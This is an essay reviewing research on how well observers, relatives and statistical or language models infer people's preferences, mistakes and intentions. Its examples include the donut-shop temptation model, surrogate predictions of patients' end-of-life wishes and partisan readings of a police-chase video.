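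The researchers asked individuals directly about mistakes only for the last two clips each person saw. When the agent had made no mistake, everybody said so. When it had made one, people recognized it in 81% of answers in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word task. If those rates held for every clip containing a mistake, two observers would agree on whether there had been one about 69% of the time in the gem puzzle and 58% in the word task. In the word task, people correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. People can therefore work out what an agent wants without noticing that it made a mistake, so observers who agree about the goal may still disagree about the mistake.

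The puzzles are also a favorable case because every mistake is in how the agent pursues its goal. Everyone who has read the rules knows that a key can be used only once, so they can see that the agent has failed. Mistakes are harder to identify when a person could have had either of two things and the observer has to decide which one they really wanted.

### The man who ended up in the donut shop

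Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied a case of this kind. A man sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which takes him past a donut shop, where he stops and eats. This is odd whichever place he prefers, because another branch of the donut shop is closer to where he started.

Their explanation uses hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. The constant k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to him today. But he prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

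The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose the man values the cafe at 20 and donuts at 10, and he starts six steps from the donut shop and eight from the cafe. At the start, the cafe has the higher discounted value, 20/9 = 2.2 against 10/7 = 1.4. At the door of the donut shop, the discounted value is 10 for donuts and only 20/3 = 6.7 for the cafe, which is two steps further on. He goes into the donut shop, although he values the cafe twice as much.

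Evans and colleagues call him naive because he plans as if his later self will weigh things as he does now. A sophisticated person is just as impatient but foresees the change of mind, so he takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Without that explanation, the detour looks pointless. Their program allows for both types, along with people who don't discount at all and people with false beliefs, and infers a person's type and preferences together.

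They ran three experiments to see whether people reason in a similar way.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive walk or the sophisticated one. They had already seen two trips that suggested the man liked the cafe best, and they knew he had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations on a three-point scale. For both walks, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation, either that he gave in to it or that he took the long way round to avoid it. They gave lower ratings to explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

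In the second experiment, observers knew nothing about the man's earlier trips, and he might be wrong about which restaurants were open. The researchers asked 31 people to explain the naive walk and 40 to explain the sophisticated one in their own words. This time, explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences were more common than those based on temptation. For the naive walk, some wrote that he wanted donuts and did not know there was a closer shop, and others that he may have liked the second shop better. Still others wrote that he was heading for the cafe and could not resist. The program gave its three highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation.

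Evans and colleagues count this as a success because the program's inferences are ambiguous in the same way as people's. But the explanations contradict each other about what the man wants. If he didn't know about the closer shop, he wanted donuts all along and his only mistake was the route he took, but if he gave in to temptation, he wanted to go to the cafe and getting donuts was his mistake.

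In the third experiment, 50 people saw three of the man's trips and were asked directly which place he preferred. Two trips ended at the donut shop and one at the cafe, which he reached by the long route. Counting his choices would suggest that he prefers donuts. In a program that allows for temptation, the detour can be evidence that he prefers the cafe. The paper's program gave this a probability of 59%, and 54% of the people chose the cafe.

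The two figures are close, and Evans and colleagues present them as a match. They also report finding little support for the idea that people assume someone values most what he chooses most often. Yet if 54% chose the cafe, up to 46% gave the answer that this idea predicts.

The uncertainty is also larger than the paper states. It gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people 7 points is one standard error:

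√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. That range includes both the model's 59% and an even split, and 54% is slightly closer to the even split.

If 27 people chose the cafe and 23 the donut shop, 604 of the 1,225 possible pairs agree, or 49%. In a large crowd with the same split, about 50% of pairs would agree, which is the lowest possible rate for a question with two answers. Even if the true majority were 68%, two observers would agree only 56% of the time.

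The model can match the group even though its members hardly agree, because the model's 59% is a degree of confidence and the observers' 54% is a share of people. If all 50 observers had been 59% confident that he preferred the cafe and had chosen the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen the cafe. A split near 59 to 41 would arise if each person picked an answer at random in proportion to their confidence, or if the group contained two camps that were each quite sure. The experiment cannot show which of these happened, and this matters to anyone who wants to use human judgment as a standard, because people share the same doubt in the first case and disagree in the second.

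Evans and colleagues justify testing their program against people by assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. Choosing between a cafe and a donut shop is such a situation. One of their two priorities for later work is to develop standards other than human inferences for judging such programs. They want systems that can help even where values are complex and people's choices are far from the best.

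### Motives inferred from one or two choices

Observers of the donut shop may have disagreed because they saw only three trips, but people can draw similar conclusions from even less evidence.

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers saw one player's choice and rated that player's motives.

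The researchers modeled a player's motives with three weights: how much the player wants money, how much they dislike ending up ahead of the other person, and how much they dislike ending up behind. Because the game has an audience, the model adds three more weights for how much the player cares what others will conclude about the first three. A player in the model therefore does some inverse planning too, by imagining what viewers will infer from each choice.

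A single choice moved observers' ratings in the directions the model predicted. They judged players who split to be less interested in money and more reluctant to take advantage of the other person, and players who stole to care more about looking like strong competitors. Houlihan and colleagues call these inferences consistent, but their evidence is mainly averages, so it is unclear how closely individual observers agreed about motives.

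Agreement was weaker when observers had to distinguish between players. Each of 20 players was presented with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councilman about to run for the state senate. Observers thought the engineer was more anxious to avoid being exploited than the councilman, even when both had chosen to split. Another group predicted how the players would feel about the result. The model matched these predictions well overall, with a concordance of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Concordance was only 0.44 for how the predictions should change from one player to another, and observers disagreed among themselves about those changes. As with Artstein's elephants and mice, easy contrasts raise the overall figure, since nearly everyone expects winners to be happier than losers.

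Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, also found that people draw orderly inferences from very few choices. Across two studies, 200 Americans watched imaginary partners choose between money for themselves and money for the participant. A partner might give up $12 so that the participant could have $31. After seeing two decisions, participants predicted what the same partner would do in five others, such as whether she would take $27 for herself or give the participant $30. The participants' predictions matched those of an ideal statistical reasoner that estimates how much weight the partner gives to the participant's welfare.

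In these tasks, an observer can take a decision to split or steal at face value, without asking whether the player stole by mistake or gave in to an urge to share that he would rather not have. The donut shop observers had to decide whether to infer the man's preference from what he did most often or from what he did when he planned ahead. This difference probably matters more than the difference in the number of choices.

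### Does everyone see anchoring as a mistake?

Anchoring is Armstrong's favorite example of a bias that almost everyone recognizes. An experimenter asks people for the last two digits of their social security number, then whether they would pay that many dollars for some chocolates, and then what they would actually pay. People with higher digits offer more. Armstrong points out that nobody defends this as a real preference for paying prices close to a number they have just heard.

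He compares this with two other cases. If people pay less for the same chocolates because the seller is rude, he expects others to disagree about whether that is a mistake, since manners don't affect flavor but may reasonably affect whom people buy from. If they pay less because the chocolates taste disgusting, he expects nearly everyone to call it a preference. In all three cases the price changes when one detail does, so we can't tell from the prices alone which change is a mistake.

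The example is persuasive, but Armstrong offers it as a prediction and cites no survey. Most research on anchoring addresses other questions. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues tested 727 people on 11 biases, including anchoring, and asked whether and how they thought each had influenced them. This measures whether people notice an influence on themselves, which is different from whether they consider it a mistake. Someone could notice that a number affected his offer and see nothing wrong with that, or fail to notice the effect in himself but call it foolish in other people.

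Much of the evidence for anchoring also comes from questions of fact. According to *What have I just done?*, people who first consider whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles give higher estimates of its length than people who first consider 70 miles. Warnings and rewards for accuracy don't appear to remove the effect. Because the river has a true length, an irrelevant number that shifts people's estimates must make some of them less accurate. A box of chocolates, however, has no true price beyond its worth to the buyer. Armstrong is probably right that most people would call the anchored price a mistake too, but no one has measured how large that majority is. His example of the rude seller would be a better test, because he expects people to disagree about it.

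### Whether people call their own choices mistakes

Economists have more direct evidence on mistakes because they have asked people about their own choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a mistake as breaking a rule that the person would follow after understanding what the rule and the choices imply. Under this definition, the person who made the choice judges whether it was a mistake.

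The researchers studied six rules that economists treat as basic to rational choice. One is that if you pick option A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. In the laboratory, 110 people first decided whether they wanted each rule to make choices on their behalf. They then chose among lotteries that the researchers had selected because people often break the rules with them. For example, a person might pick a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a third lottery, but switch to the 40% chance of $6 when the third lottery is removed. Finally, the researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices. People could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

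About 85% of people wanted to follow each rule, but wanting to did not make them any more likely to do so. When they saw that their lottery choices broke a rule they wanted to follow, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in only 13%, which suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes by their own standards. In 37% of cases they kept both the rule and the choices.

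People might have changed their choices just because a rule on a screen looks official, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed rules, such as choosing B over A if you have just chosen A over B. Only about 10% of people wanted these. They also ran an online version with 500 people. It used the independence rule, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.

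| Rule that people had chosen and then broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six sensible rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Laboratory, reversed rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Online, independence | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Online, reversed independence | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(A few people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

In the laboratory, people were much readier to give up a reversed rule than a sensible one, so they were not just obeying. But online, those who had chosen the reversed version of independence changed their lotteries to fit it as often as those who had chosen the real version. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that online participants pay less attention and that independence is hard to understand. Even so, a revised choice is poor evidence for this rule that the first choice was a mistake. People with lower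 scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those with higher scores did each about equally often.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the sensible ones look better, and that the original displays gave people no reason to break a rule. So they left out the reversed rules and called the remaining ones "choice assistants". They also let people revise all the choices that a rule concerned at once, whether or not there was a conflict.

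In their lotteries, people might break the rules to avoid regret. In one pair, the first lottery offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so the first has better odds. But the same random draw decides both lotteries, and there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would strongly regret missing the €30 that way may prefer the second lottery. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42% of 90 people chose the lottery with worse odds.

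Among 237 people in Bonn, support for individual rules ranged from about 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the rule to take the lottery with better odds.

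The two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave a chance to revise only to people who had first chosen a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues included those people, which would raise the share of intentional violations even if people behaved identically in both studies. Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that make regret easy to foresee. Neither figure is a general rate of human error, but the comparison does show that a person's verdict on their own choice can depend on how a researcher presents it.

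The regret example also shows why it is hard for an observer to tell a mistake from a preference. Choosing the lottery with worse odds can be sensible if avoiding regret is one of the things a person wants, but it is an error if only money counts. The observer has to decide what a person may reasonably want before deciding whether he made a mistake.

Another possible test is whether people stop doing something with practice. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people faced the same kinds of decision over several rounds, and fewer broke most of the rules in the last round than in the first. But 33% still broke the rule about picking A from a smaller set in their last 15 decisions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people who broke that rule changed their choices to fit it in 78% of cases. Whether the same behavior counts as a mistake may therefore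 depend on whether the test is practice or an explicit comparison.

### Correcting other people's choices

Observers sometimes act when they think someone else is about to choose badly. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which options a future participant would have. One set contained three options: €15 in six months and nothing today, €2 today and €12 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. They could remove up to two options, or leave all three and send advice, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion.

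For this set, 39% removed the least patient option. Two people drawn at random would agree on whether to remove it about 52% of the time. Across all the sets in the main part of the experiment, 38% of people never removed anything. People disagreed less about what is good for the other person than these figures suggest, because many who left the impatient option in place advised against it. Those who removed options generally believed they were helping.

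People who could restrict somebody else's choices seemed to treat impatience itself as a fault, rather than to be protecting others from momentary temptation. If temptation had been their concern, they should have intervened less when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, since nobody could then have money at once. Instead they imposed slightly more patience. The donut shop observers, by contrast, readily explained a detour by temptation.

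Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people might use themselves as a guide. People who regret their own impatience might try to save others from it, so the less patient would impose more patience. Or people might want others to live up to the standards they follow themselves, so the more patient would impose more patience. The results clearly favored the second. Opinions about real policies showed the same pattern, with people who drank less being more in favor of higher alcohol taxes in a neighboring country.

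This is a problem for Armstrong's idea that people can judge others well because they use the same mental processes to judge themselves. If each observer relies on his own preferences, patient and impatient observers will disagree about the same choice even if their mental processes are the same, and asking more observers will not remove the disagreement. People in the experiment also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did. As a result, patient people imposed stricter limits than impatient people but expected those limits to prevent others from choosing what they wanted about equally often.

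People did impose much more patience on those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who said they were content to be impatient.

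## Guessing what a known person wants or thinks

People should find it easier to judge someone they have lived with for years than to judge a stranger, and they can check their guesses by asking that person. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because doctors often have to ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

### Relatives who predict patients' choices

A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who can't. Under the usual rule, called substituted judgment, surrogates should choose what the patient would choose, even if they would choose differently for themselves. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this.

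In the studies, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

If patients wanted treatment in half of the scenarios, surrogates would be right about 50% of the time by guessing. On that assumption, their 68% accuracy corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 with patients. Surrogates know something about what patients want, but they get about a third of these life-and-death questions wrong.

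The review measured accuracy, but we can use its result to estimate how often surrogates would agree with each other. If a son and a daughter each predict 68% of their mother's yes-or-no answers correctly, and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.68 × 0.68 = 46% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.32 × 0.32 = 10%. They therefore agree on only about 56% of the questions, and are right on 82% of those.

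If they agree more often than that, they must share some of their errors. Suppose they agree on 80% of the questions and each is still right on 68%. Then both are right on 58% and both are wrong on 22%, so when they agree, they are right only about 73% of the time. Relatives can share errors without sharing a prejudice, because some questions are hard for everyone.

### Families who decide together

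Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested whether relatives predict a patient's treatment choices better as a group than alone. They recruited 64 Swiss families and randomly picked one member of each to play the patient. In a separate room, this person imagined eight states of health, such as a persistent vegetative state, and decided whether to accept treatment for three complications in each, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. The other members first predicted these decisions individually. Then they discussed all 24 scenarios together, for up to an hour and a half in some families, and agreed on a joint prediction for each.

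| Who predicts | Correct |
|---|---|
| The relative whom the patient chose | 68% |
| The relative whom Swiss law would appoint | 70% |
| The family, after discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote without discussion | 72% |
| A relative picked at random | 67% |

The differences are too small to show that any method is better than the others. The vote's score also depends on how the researchers counted ties. They counted a tied family vote as "no treatment" because they expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want treatment. When they counted ties as "treatment" instead, accuracy fell to 64%. Settling ties by coin toss would have given about 68%, halfway between the two results and hardly better than a relative picked at random.

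If three relatives were each right 67% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. The families had about three surrogates on average, although voting couldn't improve accuracy in families with only two, where ties were broken by a coin toss. Voting improved accuracy much less than it would have if errors were independent, so the relatives probably made many of the same mistakes.

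One of these mistakes was a bias toward treatment. Relatives and families were right about 85% of the time in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, but only 70% of the time where most patients refused it. Frey and colleagues separated this bias from the ability to tell which patients wanted treatment. Every method except the vote favored treatment in uncertain cases, and that exception was due only to how the researchers settled ties.

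Accuracy was lowest, at about 60%, in the eight scenarios where patients were divided. In these, only the two group methods were clearly better than chance at telling the patients apart. This is the study's best evidence that relatives benefit from pooling what they know.

### Partners who think they know

Couples' knowledge of each other varies greatly from one question to another. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey in which 667 people aged 50 or over answered questions about the end of life for themselves and for their partners. Respondents rated how important eleven things, such as not dying alone, would be to their partner on a four-point scale. They also predicted their partner's wishes about three medical treatments.

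People guessed their partner's exact rating correctly between 35% and 81% of the time, depending on the question. On average, they matched the exact rating on 5.1 of the eleven items and correctly judged whether their partner considered the item important on 8.6. They did worst on the item about choosing where to die, where 42% were wrong about whether it was important to their partner, which is not much better than chance.

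Yet more than 80% of respondents said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" did score about two-thirds of a point higher, out of eleven, than those who admitted knowing little. On medical treatments, the most confident group scored about half a point higher out of three. But many confident people were still wrong, so a doctor can't rely on a partner's certainty. According to earlier research that Meier and colleagues cite, couples who have discussed their wishes say "I don't know" less often but may not predict more accurately.

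Surrogates also tend to assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves, much as the people in Cologne did with strangers. Relatives with similar preferences may therefore agree with each other and all be wrong about the patient.

Partners may also predict less accurately because people's own wishes sometimes seem inconsistent. Meier and colleagues give the example of people who reject life-prolonging treatment but want resuscitation if their heart stops. These wishes may be consistent, however, because the resuscitation question was about the person's current health, while the treatment question was about an accident or illness that had left them incapacitated with little hope of recovery.

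### When patients change their answers

The patient's own answer is an imperfect standard if it changes from month to month. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that asked patients about their wishes more than once. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, they found that most patients' wishes were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

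A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found more change. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Patients' wishes changed with their health, mood or understanding of their illness. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

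These figures overstate how often patients change their answer from one round of questions to the next, because Murali and colleagues counted everyone who changed at least once. If patients have a 10% chance of changing their answer in each new round, 41% will have changed it at least once after five more rounds. In the better studies, each extra round was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who had changed. The reviewers also used the highest rate of change when a study reported several.

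Surrogates often have to decide whether to prolong life, but people's wishes about this can be less stable than some of their other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to living longer was stable in only 61% of them, while the importance of comfort, independence and three other goals was stable in at least 80%.

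Patients' inconsistency limits how well a surrogate can predict their answers, and the limit depends on how that inconsistency is spread across questions. Suppose patients who answer the same yes-or-no question twice give the same answer 70% of the time. If all their answers are equally likely to change, they give their usual answer about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. A surrogate who knew every patient's usual answer would then be right about 82% of the time. If patients instead have fixed views on 40% of the questions and answer the rest at random, the best possible score is 70%, and a surrogate who scored 68% would be close to that limit.

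This limit applies only to random variation. When patients change their minds because they have become sicker, the change does not lower a surrogate's score in a study where patient and surrogate answer at about the same time, but it does make a correct prediction less useful when doctors later have to act on it.

Surrogates might also be wrong because some patients have no settled preference to predict. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that in four studies, between 12% and 42% of patients with several chronic illnesses either did not want any particular life-sustaining treatment or had not formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the options with them. If a study makes such patients answer yes or no and they choose at random, their surrogates will appear wrong half the time.

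This can explain only some of the errors. Suppose patients answered 42% of the questions at random. That is the top of the range and surely an overestimate, since some of those patients had decided against treatment. Surrogates would get half of those questions right, or 21% of all the questions. To reach 68% overall, they would need to get another 47% of all the questions right, out of the 58% where the patient did have a preference. That is an accuracy of about 81%, so they would still be wrong about nearly one in five real preferences.

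If a patient has no preference, relatives who agree on an answer are deciding for the patient, and no fact about the patient's wishes can show they are wrong. On the strong reading, their answer would count as the patient's preference, but it would be odd to call this respecting the patient's own wishes.

No one can fully check a surrogate's prediction about a real patient who has lost the ability to decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that even patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before, because the illness may have changed them. They recommend hypothetical scenarios as the best available test, along with studies of people who are about to lose capacity.

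### Reading thoughts in a conversation

The psychologist William Ickes studied whether people can tell what someone else is thinking from moment to moment, an ability he calls empathic accuracy. In a typical experiment, a camera records two people talking in a waiting room. Each then watches the recording, reports their own thoughts and feelings at particular moments, and guesses the other person's. In another version, outside observers watch the recording and make the guesses. Independent raters then judge how closely each guess matches the reported thought or feeling.

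Typical scores for empathic accuracy are only 25% to 35%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*. People are poor judges of how well they read others. Accuracy tends to decline in long marriages.

A score of 30% is not comparable with the surrogates' 68%. A surrogate who tosses a coin will be right half the time, whereas someone who invents a thought at random will almost never match the target's. The score also depends on how raters treat partial matches. If they give two points for the same thought, one for a similar thought and none for a different one, an observer can score 30% by getting three thoughts in ten exactly right, or six in ten roughly right.

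Targets' own reports are also an imperfect criterion. Targets give them after the event, while watching themselves on a screen, and may forget some thoughts or leave out embarrassing ones. An observer who correctly guesses a thought the target left out may therefore be marked wrong.

### Knowing people in general

An observer can get a high score without understanding the target. In 1949, the psychologist Rosalind Dymond published a test of empathy in which two people interacted briefly and then rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence and friendliness. They also predicted how the other person would rate himself and how he would rate them. Dymond scored people as more empathic the closer their predictions were to the other person's actual ratings.

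In 1955, Lee Cronbach showed why such scores are hard to interpret. People can do well by knowing how others usually rate themselves, without learning anything about the particular person. Cronbach called this knowledge a picture of the "generalized other". For example, someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident can predict a graduate's self-rating without hearing him speak, if the stereotype is correct. Two people who tend to choose the middle of the scale will also match each other, even if they think differently.

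Cronbach's warning also applies to relatives. In the Swiss survey of couples, about 95% of respondents did not want life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated with little hope of recovery. Their partners predicted this wish correctly 81% of the time, their best result on any question. A stranger who assumed that everybody would refuse would have been right about 95% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners because they could answer "I have no idea", but even among those who made a prediction, only about 91% were right.

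Frey and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result. Surrogates predicted 74% of patients' choices correctly, and a statistical rule based on what most patients choose predicted 75%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the surrogates knew anything personal about the patients, since they may have known things the rule missed and made mistakes it avoided.

A better test uses questions on which patients disagree, because knowing what most people want then helps little. Among the Swiss families, accuracy fell to about 60% on scenarios where patients disagreed. Another test would compare a woman's predictions about her husband with his answers and with those of other men his age. If her predictions fit the other men equally well, they reflect what men his age generally want rather than anything particular to him.

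Guesses about what someone is thinking have the same problem. "He is wondering what to say next" is a reasonable guess about almost anyone talking to a stranger in a waiting room.

### Predictions by statistics and language models

If knowledge of people in general predicts patients' choices so well, a statistical program might replace the relative's guess. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one, called a patient preference predictor, that would use surveys to estimate what a patient of a given age, sex and background would choose.

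Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to build and test a model that predicts whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one version on demographic data, a second on information likely to be in medical records, and a third that also used answers about personal values. All three versions were more accurate than the patients' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The hosts of the podcast Code & Cure discuss the study in the episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*. They say that partners were right only about 58% of the time, and that age, sex and similar facts were the strongest predictors, ahead of people's stated values.

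The program's advantage is smaller than those figures suggest. Meier and colleagues analyzed couples from the same Swiss survey and found that 63% of people wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would be right 63% of the time. That is more accurate than the partners and only about eight points below the best program.

Many partners also said that they did not know. Meier and colleagues found that 27% of partners predicted the wrong answer about resuscitation. If 58% were right, about 15% must have said they did not know. Among partners who made a prediction, about 68% would then have been right, which is close to the program's 71%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two overlapping but different samples. The program may have done better mainly because it always gave an answer. That is still an advantage when somebody has to decide at the bedside, but it doesn't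 show that the program is much more accurate than partners who make a prediction.

Language models might do better if they can learn from a patient's own choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now several generations old, on 50 artificial patients whose answers they had generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then leveled off.

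They call this comparable to surrogates, but no relatives took the test. Relatives seldom see a patient make 28 clear choices between similar treatments before having to predict the next one. Artificial patients may also choose more consistently than real ones.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could better predict a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney after seeing 20 examples of that person's decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict most decisions, but the language models did not use it reliably.

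Earp and colleagues want to develop a personalized predictor by training a language model on a patient's own writings and other records, partly to answer critics who say that a prediction from age and sex, even an accurate one, does not respect a patient as an individual. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure is comparable with the surrogates' 68% only if participants gave their answers before they saw the system's.

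Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor faces a dilemma. If a patient's records show what she wanted, people can read the records themselves. If the records don't show this, the model can at best rely on what similar people want, and its answer will sound personal when it isn't. The second point is the same as Cronbach's warning, but about a model. The first is less convincing, because a record can contain useful evidence without stating the answer. A small network could use the 20 kidney decisions to predict the answer to the next question, although none of them gave that answer directly. To address Cronbach's warning, researchers would still need to test whether a network trained on one person's decisions predicts that person better than it predicts everyone else.

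## Observers with opposing political views

Unlike most relatives who misjudge a patient's wishes, people watching a police chase or a demonstration often have a political stake in what they conclude. According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people interpret evidence in ways that support their groups' beliefs, because rejecting those beliefs can estrange them from their peers. Observers with different values might therefore watch the same events and disagree about what happened, what someone intended, or whether the behavior was justified.

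### A chase that looked obvious to eight judges

In 2001, police in Georgia clocked Victor Harris driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He refused to pull over, and after a chase of about seven minutes an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralyzed from the neck down, and he sued. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled against him without letting a jury hear the case. Eight of the nine justices held that no reasonable jury could believe his account after seeing the video from the police cars, but the ninth thought the same video supported Harris.

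Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) tested the majority's claim in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* They gave 1,347 Americans a list of facts that both sides accepted, showed them the video and asked them to respond as jurors. About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car. 74% blamed Harris more than the police, 19% blamed both equally and 8% blamed the police more. But 45% agreed that the chase wasn't worth the danger to the public and that the police should have tried to arrest Harris later, in effect saying that the police made a mistake. Two random people would agree about 62% of the time on the ramming, 59% on fault and 50% on the chase.

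The dissenters were disproportionately Black, liberal, Democratic, poorer or from the Northeast, and they tended to hold egalitarian values. Kahan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers to estimate how people with particular combinations of these characteristics would respond. Among their hypothetical people, "Ron" is a rich, white, very conservative Republican from Arizona, "Bernie" is a white, left-wing professor in Vermont, and "Linda" is a Black liberal Democrat in Pennsylvania with a modest income.

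| Estimated share who agree | Ron | Average American | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 86% | 81% | 62% | 60% |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger | 24% | 44% | 73% | 77% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| The danger justified ramming the car | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |

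Most people of every type saw the danger, and observers with opposing values differed much more about blame than about risk. Ron and Linda are 26 percentage points apart on each question about danger, but 65 points apart on fault and 51 on whether the ramming was justified. Two people like Ron would agree about the ramming 77% of the time, two people like Linda 54%, and one of each 40%.

Ron and Linda are extreme types, however, and Republicans and Democrats as groups were closer together. On a six-point scale of agreement that the ramming was justified, Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07, so both groups leaned toward agreeing. Race, income, party, values and the other characteristics in the model together explained only 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, depending on the question, so most of the disagreement was among people who were alike in these ways.

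Kahan and colleagues did not ask the viewers why Harris fled. They point out that social and political groups differ in how often they think people have innocent reasons for avoiding the police, so viewers could well have disagreed about his motive too, with some thinking he panicked and others that he had something to hide.

### One protest with two causes

The chase study can't show that values caused the disagreement, because people with different values also tend to have had different experiences. Black Americans, for example, are more likely to have had bad encounters with the police. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem in *They Saw a Protest* (2012) by changing what observers believed about the protesters.

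Observers played jurors in a lawsuit over the police's decision to break up a demonstration, and all of them watched the same video of it. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a campus recruitment office, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US military.

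According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind both studies, observers with opposing outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians when they had been told the protest was for the same cause. Kahan and colleagues also found sharp disagreement between people who shared an outlook but had been told the protest was for different causes. Those people saw identical footage, so the difference must have come from what they believed about the protest.

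The law that observers applied banned intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people, according to the law blog Volokh Conspiracy. The verdict therefore depended both on what people did, such as whether they blocked a door, and on what they intended, which partly determines whether they threatened anyone. Two observers could agree about every movement on the screen and still reach different verdicts because they disagreed about intent.

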